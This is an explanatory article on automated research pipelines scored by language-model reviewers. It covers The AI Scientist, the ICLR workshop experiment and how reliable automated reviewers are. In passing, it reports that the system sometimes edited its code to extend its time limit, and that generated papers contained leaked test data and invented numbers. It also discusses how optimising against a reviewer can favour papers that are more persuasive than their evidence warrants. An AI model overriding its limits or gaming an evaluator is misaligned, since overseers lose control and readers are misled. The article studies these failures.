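# Automated research pipelines scored by language-model reviewers

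## How a research pipeline and its reviewer fit together

A research pipeline is a chain of language-model calls and software tools that turns a topic into ideas, experiments and a written paper. An automated reviewer is one or more language models that read a paper and return roughly what a human referee would: a written review, numerical scores and often an accept-or-reject verdict. When the two are joined, the system can turn a one-line topic into a scored manuscript without a person reading anything in between.

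Many of these systems do research on machine learning itself, because its experiments are computer programs, which a model can run without a laboratory. Unlike a chatbot that a researcher directs, these systems choose at least some of their own next steps. In their survey of the field, *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) count a system as autonomous only if it picks its own next action within at least one stage of the research.

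### One run from start to finish

In a hypothetical run, a developer enters the topic of how to train small image classifiers when some of the training labels are wrong. The pipeline prompts a language model to generate twenty ideas, each with a title, a reason to pursue it and a plan for an experiment. The pipeline then searches a database of published papers and drops six ideas that somebody has already tried. The model ranks the other fourteen, and the top eight go forward.

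Next, the model writes a training script for each idea, runs it, reads the errors and output, and edits the script until it works or the budget runs out. To save money, *ScientistTwo* (2026), a real pipeline, tries each idea on part of a benchmark (a standard set of test problems) before running it on the full set. In the invented run, three of the eight experiments never give a usable result. The other five each leave a folder of code, logs and charts.

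The model drafts five papers from those folders. It uses its own notes to fill in a conference template section by section, looking up citations while it writes. The drafts look like other machine-learning papers, with an abstract, a related-work section and a results table.

A new model call with no memory of the writing then reviews each paper, using a version of the instructions that conferences give to human referees. Scores vary from call to call, so developers usually make several. *The Agentic Scientist* (2026) uses five calls to a small OpenAI model, each reading the text extracted from the PDF. Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2026) built the pipeline known as The AI Scientist. In *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*, they add a further call that reads all five reviews and makes the decision. The five invented papers receive average scores of 4.2, 4.8, 5.0, 5.4 and 6.1 out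 of 10. The pipeline keeps the paper that scored 6.1 and discards the rest.

The surviving paper presents one idea and one set of results. It does not mention the nineteen other ideas, the three failed experiments or the four lower-scoring papers. This is one reason Ding and colleagues do not treat a finished manuscript as a discovery. The manuscript's main claim may rest on a weak comparison, a run that nobody can reproduce, a citation to a nonexistent paper, or a result that the system picked afterwards from many attempts.

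### What a score means at a conference

Automated reviewers use forms and scales taken from human peer review. One of the largest machine learning conferences is the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS). On its 2026 form, each reviewer rates a paper's quality, clarity, significance and originality from 1 to 4, then gives an overall score from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept). "Quality" includes what reviewers elsewhere call soundness, meaning whether the paper's evidence supports its claims.

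Review scales vary, so comparing reported scores directly can mislead. A 6 is the top mark on the NeurIPS form, but many automated reviewers score out of 10, where a 6 is only a weak accept. *FARS* (2026), which applies one such reviewer to the output of many pipelines, uses 6 as its acceptance threshold.

Human committees have no such fixed cutoff. At the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), several reviewers post scores, the authors reply and revise, and the reviewers may then change their scores. An area chair, a senior researcher responsible for a batch of papers, discusses borderline cases with them. The "threshold" at a human venue is therefore the range of average scores where decisions shift from mostly rejections to mostly acceptances. ICLR (2026) reports accepting 5,355 of 19,525 valid submissions, or 27.4%. The conference accepted about 39% of the 13,763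 papers that received a decision.

Conferences also host workshops, smaller meetings on a narrow theme, which run their own review with a lower bar. The NeurIPS reviewing guidelines describe workshop ideas as possibly "only partially supported or in progress", and authors may later submit the same work to the main conference if the workshop was non-archival. A paper said to have "passed peer review" may have been accepted by a workshop or a main conference, though the two differ greatly in selectivity. Yamada and colleagues give acceptance rates of 70% for one ICLR 2025 workshop and 32% for that year's main conference.

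Human reviewers, too, judge mainly the text. Neither conference requires them to open the supplementary material, where authors put their code and data. An automated reviewer that matches human scores perfectly would therefore match judgements that may have been made without running or checking anything.

### True quality, the evaluator and the gap between them

In *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026), Amazon researcher Akhbari proposes notation that separates a score from the quality it is supposed to measure. The function *q* takes a task *x* and an output *y*, here a topic and a paper, and returns the paper's true quality on whatever dimensions matter. For research, these are whether the findings are correct, new and important. In practice nobody can compute *q*, and even experts with a month and access to the code would only be estimating it, though they would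 come closer than a quick reader.

The evaluator, *e*, is what the system can compute and what it optimizes instead. It might be a person or a programmatic fitness function, which is a fixed program that runs or checks a result and returns a number. In the pipelines discussed here, it is a learned judge, a model whose score comes from training on text or human ratings, and its output is the proxy score. Akhbari lets *e* grade the whole trajectory *τ*, the record of every step in a run, and treats grading only the final paper as a special case. Many automated reviewers grade only the final paper, so they cannot detect a crashed experiment or an untuned baseline unless the paper mentions it.

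The proxy-quality gap for a given run is then

Δ(τ) = | ω(e(τ)) − ω(q(x, y(τ))) |

where *y(τ)* is the paper that the run produced and *ω* is whatever rule boils several ratings down to one number. Because of the absolute value, a gap can mean an underrated paper or an overrated one. A pipeline that keeps its top scorer mostly has to worry about overrated ones. Suppose someone could look up *q* for the five invented papers:

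| Paper | Proxy score *e* | True quality *q* | *e* − *q* |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.2 | 4.9 | −0.7 |
| B | 4.8 | 5.6 | −0.8 |
| C | 5.0 | 4.9 | +0.1 |
| D | 5.4 | 5.5 | −0.1 |
| E | 6.1 | 4.6 | +1.5 |

This reviewer's errors average zero over the five papers, since both columns have a mean of 5.1. Yet the pipeline keeps E, the weakest, and throws away B, the best. Suppose that in E's experiments the model tried eight settings for its new method and left the older method on its defaults. The write-up mentions a comparison with "a standard baseline", which is true, and the reviewer scores it highly for clarity. The numbers are extreme to make the mechanism visible, but the assumption that errors average zero is common. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (2026) assumes that a reviewer who verifies a paper scores it on its true value, and that a reviewer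 who does not verify it gives the true value plus an error that averages zero. That error covers both random noise and deliberate gaming. An error can average zero over all papers and still be large and positive for the one ranked first.

Akhbari treats the reviewer as part of the system rather than as outside equipment. It is one of eight components, which also include the agents, their tools and the rule for who acts next. The reviewer is included because a pipeline's second version may score higher than its first either by finding better papers or by finding more papers that its evaluator overrates, and the final score alone doesn't show which. The same agents with the same tools will also score higher if the developer runs them several times and reports the best result.

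Goodhart's law says that a measure tends to stop tracking its target once people or systems optimize for the measure. *Review Arcade* (2026) applies this to language-model reviews, warning that they agree fairly well with human reviews now but may not once they are used in decisions.

### Four points at which a score can act

A score affects the research through selection pressure, meaning how strongly a process favours high scores. This pressure depends on where in the system the score has consequences, and a score that is only logged has no effect.

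The invented run used its score to choose among finished papers. Keeping the best of five hundred papers applies much more selection pressure than keeping the best of five, but each extra candidate requires a whole research run. This kind of selection doesn't change the model that writes the papers, because it only picks from what the pipeline has produced. It can still change a headline figure considerably. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) cites results from MLE-bench, a set of 75 old data-science competitions, in which an agent reached medal standard in 16.9% of single attempts but at least once in eight attempts 34.1% of the time. A hidden test graded those attempts rather than a reviewer, but a reviewer's score also means little unless the number of attempts is reported with it.

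A score can also guide revision. The reviewer's comments go back to the writing model, which edits the paper and submits it again. For the same money, this puts more pressure on the score than choosing among papers does, because the writer receives reasons along with the number and can address them. In *AppliedScientist* (2026), the average score of 30 papers rose from 5.37 to 6.53 under the reviewer that guided the changes, and the number scoring at least 6 went from 12 to all 30. (The second average uses each paper's best revision, so it partly reflects selection.) Such a rise may be entirely deserved. ScientistTwo, for example, has a "rebuttal agent" that answers criticism by running more experiments, which can make a paper sounder as well as better defended. But the gains can be uneven. Over 12 runs of *HLER* (2026), a pipeline for economics, the reviewer's marks rose by an average of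 2.1 points for clarity and 0.3 for novelty. Revision also doesn't always raise scores. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), agents grade their own ideas, experiments and papers and revise up to three times when a grade falls below a threshold. At the paper stage, revision mostly left the score unchanged or lowered it. Revision normally affects only the paper being revised.

Developers can also use a reviewer's scores to train the model that writes the papers. In reinforcement learning, they have a model produce many outputs, score them, and adjust the model's weights so that high-scoring kinds of output become more likely. *Can AI Be a Good Peer Reviewer?* (2026), a survey, describes a pair of models that works this way. CycleReviewer, which learned to imitate human scores, supplies the reward for CycleResearcher, which writes manuscripts. Of the four uses of a reviewer,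 training can push the writer hardest toward what the reviewer favors. It can draw on far more scored drafts than any one project would produce, and whatever habit it rewards shows up in every later paper, including those no reviewer scores. If the reviewer favors confident abstracts, the writer can learn to produce them without anyone having noticed the bias.

The last use is easy to overlook because it happens outside the pipeline. Developers often use the automated reviewer's average score to decide which model, prompts and software version to keep. Yamada and colleagues compared configurations of their system this way. The Agentic Scientist compares models and the software around them by reviewer score, but warns that the score measures perceived quality, not correctness. FARS ranks whole systems, reporting an average of 5.00 for its own 165 papers and 2.74 for 110 papers from earlier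 pipelines. Each decision applies little selection pressure, since developers compare only a handful of versions, and averaging over many papers cancels much of the random error that counted against paper B. But averaging does not cancel a preference that the reviewer applies to every paper. If a version happens to suit that preference, developers keep it and build the next version from it, and the selection isn't visible in any individual paper.

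Some developers have begun to automate this step too. *ARIS* (2026) includes a prototype that analyzes its usage logs and proposes changes to its own instructions. Another model grades each proposal, only those scoring at least 7 out of 10 pass, and the user makes the final decision. Without the user, and with many more proposals, the selection pressure on the instructions would start to resemble that of training.

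A developer could use the score in all four places by choosing the software version with the best average score, training the writer on the reviewer's scores, revising each draft against the reviewer's comments and submitting the highest-scoring of five papers. If the same reviewer is used at every step, its blind spots bias the results in the same direction.

Each instruction in an automated research pipeline can be harmless on its own. The developers ask one model to write a clear and convincing paper and another to grade it fairly, by the criteria of a good conference. A rule then keeps whichever version scores higher. Can the system as a whole still favour papers that are more persuasive than their evidence warrants?

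*Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (2026) reports that asking a model to anticipate criticism can change the claims it makes, even before a reviewer sees the text, and that an evaluator can then prefer the changed version. *PaperAnchor* (2026) provides some contrary evidence. Its experimenters expected writers under reviewer pressure to gain points while their numbers drifted away from the data. One writer's score rose by about 6 points inside the loop, but the confirmed error rate per number stayed small and did not consistently rise. When the experimenters removed the step that kept the best of three drafts, fresh reviews found no reliable improvement. Some of these reviews came from a held-out judge, which had given the writers no feedback. Much of the rise seems to come from selecting the highest of several noisy scores, which is a milder problem than the expected drift from the data.

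## The AI Scientist and the papers that passed human review

The AI Scientist has the fullest public record of any automated research pipeline. Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, built it with researchers from Oxford, the University of British Columbia and the Vector Institute in Toronto. They have described it in three publications. *The AI Scientist* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) presented a version that needed a human-written program as the starting point for each topic. *The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025) dropped that requirement and reported that one of the system's papers had scored high enough for acceptance at a workshop. The *Nature* article of March 2026, by Yamada and colleagues, covers both versions and adds measurements across many language models. The record comes largely from the developers, as six of the *Nature* article's eight authors are employees of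 or consultants to Sakana AI.

### From idea to manuscript

The older, template-based version starts from a small working program, such as one that trains a tiny language model on the works of Shakespeare, and one or two example ideas. A language model then proposes new ideas one at a time and adds each to an archive. It reads the archive before each proposal, so later ideas vary or extend earlier ones. Each entry has a title, an experimental plan and the model's own scores out of ten for interestingness, feasibility and novelty. Lu and colleagues observed that these scores can be too high. To check novelty, the model can run up to ten rounds of queries on Semantic Scholar, a database of academic papers, and it drops an idea if it finds a paper that overlaps heavily.

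Next, a coding assistant called Aider edits the starting program and runs up to five experiments in order. If a run crashes, Aider reads the error message and tries again, up to four times. Each experiment is limited to two hours. After every experiment, Aider writes lab-journal-style notes, which it later uses to write the paper. In 2024, a batch of about fifty ideas took around 12 hours on eight high-end graphics processors, and a finished paper cost $10 to $15.

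The experiments could go wrong in ways that readers of the paper would struggle to spot. Yamada and colleagues found that, on language-modelling tasks, the generated code often leaked upcoming text into the small model's input, which made its predictions look far better than they were. When experiments ran too long, the system sometimes tried to edit the code to extend the time limit.

The template-free version, which produced the workshop papers, writes its code from scratch. It begins with something like the abstract of a grant proposal and then runs a tree search. Each node is one complete attempt at an experiment, with a plan, a program, results and charts. The system marks a node as buggy if the program crashes or if a vision-language model (one that reads images as well as text) finds the charts unclear or misleading. It grows the tree by repairing buggy nodes and refining working ones,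 several at a time.

The search has four stages, each with its own tree:

1. **Preliminary investigation.** The system writes a simple prototype, and the stage ends when one runs.
2. **Hyperparameter tuning.** It adjusts training settings such as the learning rate until training settles down and the code works on at least two datasets.
3. **Research agenda.** It tests the actual idea until the budget runs out.
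4. **Ablation studies.** It removes or changes parts of the method to see which ones matter, again until the budget runs out.

At the end of each stage, a language model compares the candidate nodes and picks one as the root of the next tree. For the workshop papers, the developers allowed 21 nodes in the first stage and 12 in each of the others, with up to an hour per node. The system also repeats selected experiments with different random seeds to get averages and error bars. However, when the developers prompt a model to find the biggest problem with an experiment, they forbid it to criticise weak statistics, on the grounds that later steps will deal with them.

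A reasoning model then drafts the paper from summaries of the experiments and revises it several times. To help, a program flags formatting errors and the vision-language model compares each figure with its caption. The full process takes between several hours and about 15 hours. The Automated Reviewer, which runs on OpenAI's o4-mini, then grades the paper with its five reviews and a meta-review.

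### Which judgements change the research

Language models evaluate the work at many points in this process, and most of those evaluations take effect before the Automated Reviewer receives a paper.

| What the model judges | Which model judges it | What the judgement does |
|---|---|---|
| How interesting, feasible and novel an idea is | The model that proposed it | Goes into the archive with the idea |
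| Whether the idea already exists | The same model, using a literature search | Can remove the idea |
| Whether the charts are clear | A vision-language model | Can mark the experiment as buggy |
| Which working experiment to develop | GPT-4o | Steers the tree search |
| Which experiment is the best of a stage | A language-model evaluator | Sets the starting point for the next stage |
| How good the finished paper is | The Automated Reviewer | Grades the paper and helps compare versions |

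The original design gave the last row a larger role. Lu and colleagues described an archive that could include the review scores of completed papers, so that the model could use the scores of its earlier ideas when proposing new ones. This would have created a feedback loop in which the reviewer's scores influenced the direction of the research. In the runs they reported, however, they generated all the ideas before any papers were reviewed, because this was faster, and saw no drop in the average review score. This is weak evidence about whether the loop would have distorted the research, since they judged the effect by the same score.

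In the template-free system, the review comes at the end. Yamada and colleagues note that the pipeline cannot yet respond to a review or use it to revise a paper. The scores in the reported runs were therefore used to grade finished papers and compare versions of the system, and did not affect the text of any individual paper.

The evaluator inside the tree search is also a learned judge, and it repeatedly keeps one experiment and discards the rest. GPT-4o chooses which node to develop based on performance figures, the look of the training curves and the quality of the plots. A flattering chart could therefore lead GPT-4o to select a flawed experiment well before the paper is written. Measured results constrain the search to some extent. Yamada and colleagues say in their supplement that the system moves from tuning to the main research when its code beats a baseline on preset metrics, but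 the language model chooses those metrics itself, right after it has settled on the idea.

### Rising scores and the reviewer that measured them

Yamada and colleagues used the Automated Reviewer to test whether better language models produce better papers. They ran the pipeline with models released between 2023 and 2025, from GPT-4 to Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and plotted the average paper score against each model's release date. Scores rose with newer models, and release date accounted for about half of the variation (R² = 0.517, p < 0.00001). Sakana AI has called this relationship between release date and score a "scaling law". Papers from the most recent models scored, on average, close to borderline for a workshop.

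Each template-free point on that chart averages only six papers, two for each of three ideas, and each template-based point averages only three, one per idea. The trend across all the models is strong enough to be credible despite these small samples, but the position of any single model means little.

The second finding is that papers scored higher when the system had a larger computing budget. Using Claude Sonnet 4, the team varied the total number of experiments in the last two stages of the search from 4 to 32. For each budget, they generated six papers from three ideas and had the reviewer score each paper five times, which the chart reports as a sample of 30. Scoring a paper five times reduces the noise in its score but adds no information about how the system would do on other ideas, so error bars computed from 30 scores will make the result look more general than it is.

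A bigger search could raise the score by finding an experiment that works better, or by giving the evaluator between stages more chances to find one that a language model rates highly. The judge that guides the search and the one that scores the paper are both OpenAI models and may well share some preferences.

The choice of reviewer also strongly affects the scores. In 2024, Lu and colleagues used a reviewer built on GPT-4o to score papers about diffusion models, which generate data by gradually removing noise. The papers by Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 3.82 out of 10, and the best scored 6, roughly the average for an accepted NeurIPS paper, so they wrote that the system could exceed the acceptance threshold of a top conference, as judged by their reviewer. The 2026 supplement by Yamada and colleagues rescores what are almost certainly the same papers, since the models, the number of ideas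 and the costs match, and the number of finished papers differs by one. The average is now 2.97 and the best score is 4. Across all three topics and four language models in that set, no paper scores above 5.

That drop of 0.85 points is slightly larger than the range of the computing-power chart's vertical axis, which runs from 3.2 to 4.0. Each chart uses one reviewer throughout, so the drop doesn't invalidate the trends. But a statement such as "these papers are close to the bar" depends heavily on which model the developers used as the reviewer.

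Some of the rise probably reflects better research. Newer models write better code, and when the developers read the template-based papers themselves, like the automated reviewer, they ranked Claude 3.5 Sonnet's first and GPT-4o's second. But newer models also write more polished prose, and a reviewer that reads only the text may score that higher too. Blind human ratings of papers from old and new models would help show how much of the rise comes from each. The team reports outside human reviews of only three papers, all from one version of the system.

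### An independent test of the first version

Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025), in *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist*, tested the 2024 system without Sakana's involvement. Five of twelve experiments failed because of coding errors, and four of the seven manuscripts contained wrong or invented numbers. If the seven manuscripts came from the seven experiments that ran, only three of the twelve experiments led to a paper without wrong or invented numbers.

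The novelty check also worked badly. It labeled established techniques as new, including micro-batching, which splits a batch of training examples into smaller pieces. A search of paper titles and abstracts can easily miss techniques that practitioners know well but no longer publish papers about. Yamada and colleagues concede that the system can reinvent an existing idea without noticing. But they also report that it once proposed an idea that a human team later pursued independently, executed better, and published in a physics journal.

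The developers' showcase paper from 2024 was better than most of those that Beel and colleagues saw. Lu and colleagues checked its main table against the experiment logs, and the numbers matched exactly. However, the paper described a rise in error from 0.090 to 0.093 on one dataset as a "3.3% improvement", although lower is better. It also named the wrong graphics processors, because the model had no access to that information. The automated reviewer gave the paper a 5 and rejected it. Its criticisms of the small datasets and the amount of computing required were sensible, but it only partly caught the faults that the developers considered most serious.

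Twelve experiments are a small sample, and both the language models and the pipeline have improved greatly since then. Still, a reviewer with only the PDF could hardly detect the invented numbers that Beel and colleagues found.

### The workshop experiment

To get an outside judgement, the team submitted papers to human reviewers at the ICLR 2025 workshop "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", which solicits work on the limits of deep learning, including ideas that failed. The conference leadership, the workshop organizers and the ethics board of the University of British Columbia agreed to the experiment in advance. The organizers and the team settled on three submissions to avoid overburdening the reviewers.

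People did not edit the papers, but they chose which ones to submit, and they had plenty to choose from. Yamada and colleagues give the numbers behind each submission:

| Submitted paper | Ideas generated | Experiment attempts | Write-ups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compositional regularization | 25 (shared) | 8 | 24 |
| Label noise and calibration | 25 (shared) | 6 | 7 |
| Pest detection | 136 | 16 | 6 |

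The two core machine-learning papers came from the same pool of 25 ideas. In total, people reduced 161 ideas, 30 experiment attempts and 37 write-ups to three papers. For the pest-detection paper, they found a suitable dataset and then picked an idea that fitted it.

In the *Nature* article, Yamada and colleagues list three criteria for the selection: the idea had to suit the workshop's topic, the code had to implement the idea correctly and run without errors, and the manuscript had to be properly formatted. Earlier accounts describe more judgement than these criteria suggest. In 2025, Yamada and colleagues wrote that they picked the best manuscript for each idea after inspecting its "overall coherence and scientific quality". Sakana AI's *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025) describes the three submissions as those the team thought were best,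 taking diversity into account. It seems fairest to treat the submissions as what expert readers considered the system's best work.

The workshop reviewed 43 papers, including these three. Reviewers knew that some submissions came from an AI system but not which ones, and they could decline to review any that might be AI-generated. The compositional regularization paper received scores of 6, 7 and 6, an average of 6.33, and ranked in the top 45% of submissions, or around nineteenth place. Its score was above the average acceptance threshold, and the other two papers scored below it.

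The team then withdrew the successful paper, as they had agreed with the organizers before submitting it. They did not want to set a precedent for publishing fully automated research before the field had rules for it. Because of the withdrawal, the organizers never carried out the meta-review that normally decides acceptance, so the paper had passing scores from its reviewers but no formal acceptance from the workshop. The organizers told the team that they would in all likelihood have accepted it, though Sakana AI acknowledges that a rejection was still possible.

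The developers also reviewed all three papers themselves. They concluded that none met the standard of the main ICLR conference and that one met the bar for a workshop. With its usual instructions, the Automated Reviewer also put all three below the conference bar. After the developers adjusted the instructions for a workshop, it put one paper above the bar, the same one the human reviewers had favoured. Picking one of the three at random would have matched the human reviewers' choice a third of the time.

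### What one pass in three means

The workshop accepted 70% of its submissions. If each of The AI Scientist's three papers had had an independent 70% chance of passing, the expected number of passes would have been 2.1, and the chance of at least one would have been 1 − 0.3³, or 97%. The chance of two or more would have been 78%, but only one paper passed. The result therefore doesn't suggest that the system's papers were as good as typical submissions, though it doesn't rule this out, since three typical submissions would produce one pass or none 22% of the time.

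Three papers are too few to estimate a success rate. A standard 95% confidence interval for one success in three attempts runs from about 1% to 91%. A system whose papers passed one time in five would have had a roughly even chance of at least one pass in this experiment. In 2025 Yamada and colleagues said they aimed to see whether the system could produce at least one paper that survived review, and they left how often it could do so to future work.

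Selection makes the rate even harder to interpret. Yamada and colleagues argue that without the human filtering the same three papers would still have existed, alongside others, at a higher total cost. This correctly defends the claim that a machine wrote a passing paper, since the people who chose the paper didn't write it. But a user who runs the pipeline once does not get the best of many drafts. If the experts had any skill at choosing, the other 34 write-ups would have done worse on average than the three they submitted. Some of the 34 might also have passed, because 24 of the 37 write-ups developed the idea behind the successful paper, and the same reviewers could have accepted another draft of that research.

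The result also dates from early 2025. Models have improved so much since then that the one paper that passed and the two that failed are a poor guide to what a pipeline built in late 2026 would achieve.

### Carl, Zochi and the meaning of "AI-generated"

Two other companies, Autoscience and Intology, reported acceptances at ICLR 2025 for their systems, Carl and Zochi. Much of the detail about how people helped these systems comes from Sakana AI and its collaborators, who were also competing to claim the first acceptance and so had a reason to stress the differences.

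Carl's papers went to the conference's Tiny Papers track, which has lower requirements than most workshops and aims to be inclusive. According to Sakana AI, people wrote the related-work section, polished the language and corrected the citations and formatting. The track accepted the papers although the reviewers' average recommendation was to reject. Organizers may have good reasons for this, such as encouraging newcomers, but it means that an accepted paper can have review scores below the bar. The paper from The AI Scientist scored above the bar but never received a formal acceptance.

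Zochi's developers present its work as a collaboration between people and AI. Yamada and colleagues say that people steered its experiments and made the publication-quality figures by hand. In May 2025 Intology announced that a Zochi paper had been accepted to the main conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics, a leading venue for language research with a much higher bar than a workshop. How much credit the system deserves depends on what people contributed. Steering an experiment can matter more than writing a section of the paper, because someone who recognizes a dead end early may determine the result.

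Yamada and colleagues do not report what the reviewers of Carl's and Zochi's submissions knew about the papers' origin. A reviewer who suspects that a machine wrote a paper may score it lower after looking harder for invented citations, or score it higher because curiosity makes them more lenient. At Sakana's workshop, all reviewers had the same warning about all 43 papers, which at least spread any such effect across human and AI submissions.

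### What the reviewers could tell from the paper

The successful workshop paper illustrates what careful readers can miss. It proposed a penalty to help neural networks handle new combinations of familiar parts, such as arithmetic expressions not seen in training. The penalty discouraged large changes in the network's representation from one step of the input to the next. The paper concluded that the penalty did not help and sometimes did harm. The original idea included tests on machine translation and other realistic tasks, but the finished paper reported only tests on synthetic arithmetic.

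When the developers examined the code, they found that about 57% of the test examples also appeared in the training data. This overlap makes the results hard to interpret as a test of how the network handles new expressions. The developers had screened the submissions for code that ran and matched the idea, but they had not caught the overlap.

The description of the method was also misleading. The code applied the penalty to the input embeddings, the numbers that represent each symbol as it enters the network. The developers thought that readers might take it to apply to the hidden states, the network's running memory of what it has read. In one of the two reviews that Yamada and colleagues published, the reviewer made this mistake, praised the baseline and gave the paper a 7. In the other, the reviewer recommended acceptance with a confidence of 2, which reviewers use to acknowledge that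 they may well have missed central parts of the paper.

The reviewers asked sensible questions, including why the penalty should work at all and whether the result would hold for other kinds of network. But they had only a four-page paper to go on, and a negative result is especially hard to judge from the text. A report that a method did not improve accuracy could mean that the idea was bad or that it was badly implemented.

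Passing review in this way is good evidence that a system can produce a manuscript that experts, reading it blind, find worth discussing at a workshop. That was in doubt in 2024. Passing is much weaker evidence that the findings are correct, because the reviewers never tested them. Yamada and colleagues themselves advise readers not to take the system's scientific content at face value and to treat its papers as hints of ideas worth following up.

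The workshop reviewers had no part in producing the papers, which strengthens the experiment's evidence. The system had never received their comments or trained on their scores, and the developers disclosed how many papers they submitted. The evidence would be weaker if developers submitted papers in bulk and announced only the acceptances. A pipeline whose papers are accepted 10% of the time has a 27% chance of at least one acceptance from three submissions and an 88% chance from twenty.

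## What automated reviewers measure and what they miss

Most of what is known about the quality of The AI Scientist's papers comes from its Automated Reviewer. Yamada and colleagues tested that reviewer in the most common way, by comparing its verdicts with past conference decisions.

### Matching past decisions

ICLR publishes its submissions and decisions, including rejections. To validate an automated reviewer, developers give it submissions without the decisions and count how often its verdict matches the conference's. The false positive rate is the share of rejected papers that the reviewer would accept, and the false negative rate is the share of accepted papers that it would reject.

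Plain accuracy is a poor measure of an automated reviewer because conferences reject most submissions. On the ICLR papers from 2017 to 2024 that Yamada and colleagues used, a program that rejected everything would be right 65% of the time. Balanced accuracy averages the success rates on accepted and rejected papers, so the same program would score only 50%.

The decisions may also have been in the language model's training data. The team therefore tested the reviewer on 1,000 papers from 2017 to 2024 and then on papers from 2025, which came out after the training data ended. For a human comparison, they used a 2021 experiment in which the NeurIPS organizers sent about 10% of submissions to two independent committees. They treated one committee's decisions as the reference and the other's as the predictions.

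| | Human committee (NeurIPS 2021) | Automated Reviewer (ICLR 2017–2024) | Automated Reviewer (ICLR 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| Accuracy | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| F1 score | 0.49 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| False positive rate | 0.17 | 0.45 | 0.52 |
| False negative rate | 0.52 | 0.17 | 0.17 |

On the 2025 papers, the Automated Reviewer has the same balanced accuracy as the human committee, but its two error rates are reversed. The human committee accepted 17% of the papers that the other committee had rejected and rejected 52% of those it had accepted. The Automated Reviewer would accept 52% of the papers that ICLR rejected and reject 17% of those it accepted. It would accept about two thirds of the 2025 sample, whereas the conference accepted 44%.

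Some of this difference is just strictness, because two committees that each accept about a quarter of submissions can't wrongly accept very many. A developer could make the Automated Reviewer stricter by requiring a higher score for acceptance, which would lower its false positive rate and raise its false negative rate. The published figures cover only one cutoff, so it is unclear how much each rate would change.

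Yamada and colleagues also report that the Automated Reviewer beats humans on F1 score, 0.67 to 0.49. F1 combines the share of a reviewer's acceptances that were right with the share of good papers it accepted. It also tends to rise with the share of good papers in the sample. Random decisions score 0.48 on the 2025 ICLR papers, almost matching the 0.49 that humans scored on a different sample. The human figures imply that the NeurIPS committees accepted roughly a quarter of their papers. With the same error rates on that mix of papers, the Automated Reviewer would score about 0.50, so nearly all of its advantage comes from the difference in samples.

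The reference decisions are noisy too. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* that NeurIPS ran the two-committee experiment in 2014 and 2021, and each time one committee rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. Even a reviewer who knew each paper's true quality would disagree with many conference decisions, so some of the Automated Reviewer's apparent errors are probably the committee's. The human and automated figures also come from different venues. Yamada and colleagues acknowledge this, and explain that ICLR is the only main machine-learning conference that releases all its decisions, while NeurIPS ran the only modern experiment of this kind. Even so, the gap in false positive rates is too large to dismiss, because the reviewer's 0.52 has a margin of error of about 0.10 either way and so remains far above the human figure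 of 0.17.

### What an acceptance is worth

The value of an acceptance depends on the error rates and on the share of candidates that are good. Suppose a pipeline produces 1,000 papers, and a paper "meets the bar" if a conference would accept it. The table applies the error rates above to the case where 5% of the papers meet the bar and the case where 32% do, which was ICLR's acceptance rate in 2025.

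| Papers that meet the bar | Whose error rates | Good papers accepted | Weak papers accepted | Share of accepted papers that meet the bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 of 1,000 | Automated Reviewer | 42 | 494 | 8% |
| 50 of 1,000 | Human committee | 24 | 162 | 13% |
| 320 of 1,000 | Automated Reviewer | 266 | 354 | 43% |
| 320 of 1,000 | Human committee | 154 | 116 | 57% |

When good papers are rare, most accepted papers are weak, whoever reviews them. If 50 of 1,000 papers are good, the Automated Reviewer accepts 42 of them, along with 494 weak ones.

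The Automated Reviewer's rejections are more informative than its acceptances. An acceptance raises the odds that a paper meets the bar by a factor of about 1.6 (0.83 divided by 0.52), while a rejection lowers them by a factor of about 2.8. For the human committee, the two factors are reversed. If 5% of papers meet the bar, fewer than 2% of the papers that the Automated Reviewer rejects do. A developer could reasonably use such a reviewer to throw out weak drafts, but its acceptance is weak evidence that a draft is good.

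These calculations assume that the error rates are the same for machine-written papers as for human-written ones, which may not be true. Many papers that ICLR rejects are near misses, and a pipeline's failures may be easier to recognize. The Automated Reviewer gave none of the template-based AI Scientist papers in Yamada and colleagues' supplement more than 5 out of 10. But it could be more likely to accept a fluent paper with invented numbers than a clumsy human paper with real ones.

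### Papers with deliberately broken reasoning

An automated reviewer can match conference decisions reasonably well without detecting whether a paper's argument is sound, because topic, writing quality and the size of the claimed improvement may help predict the decision. Dycke and Gurevych (2025) tested reasoning separately in *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*. To isolate its effect, they made small edits that broke the logic of 133 papers accepted at leading AI and language-processing conferences, then compared reviews of the original and edited versions.

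They treat a paper's logic as a hierarchy in which methods produce results, results support conclusions, and conclusions support the main finding. A language model extracted this hierarchy from each paper and then damaged one link in one of three ways:

- **The finding.** The edit makes the main finding stronger than the conclusions allow, for example by turning a correlation into a cause or removing a condition.
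- **A conclusion.** The edit adds a claim that no experiment supports. One paper reported a 5% gain in accuracy on a set of maths problems, and the edited version added "an even greater improvement of 7%".
- **A result.** The edit weakens or reverses a result and leaves the conclusion alone. In one table, a consistency score of 0.907 became 0.807.

Dycke and Gurevych made 391 versions of papers in which they damaged the logic. Any edit might change a review by chance, so they also made 540 versions with harmless changes, such as British spelling, passive sentences, small language errors or a different layout. If a reviewer notices broken logic, the damaged versions should receive more comments about soundness, a smaller share of positive remarks and lower scores than the harmless versions.

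None of the twelve automated reviewers in the ranking showed a statistically significant difference on any of the three measures. The twelve included plain prompts to models such as GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3, a system in which several agents discuss the paper, and two models trained on peer reviews.

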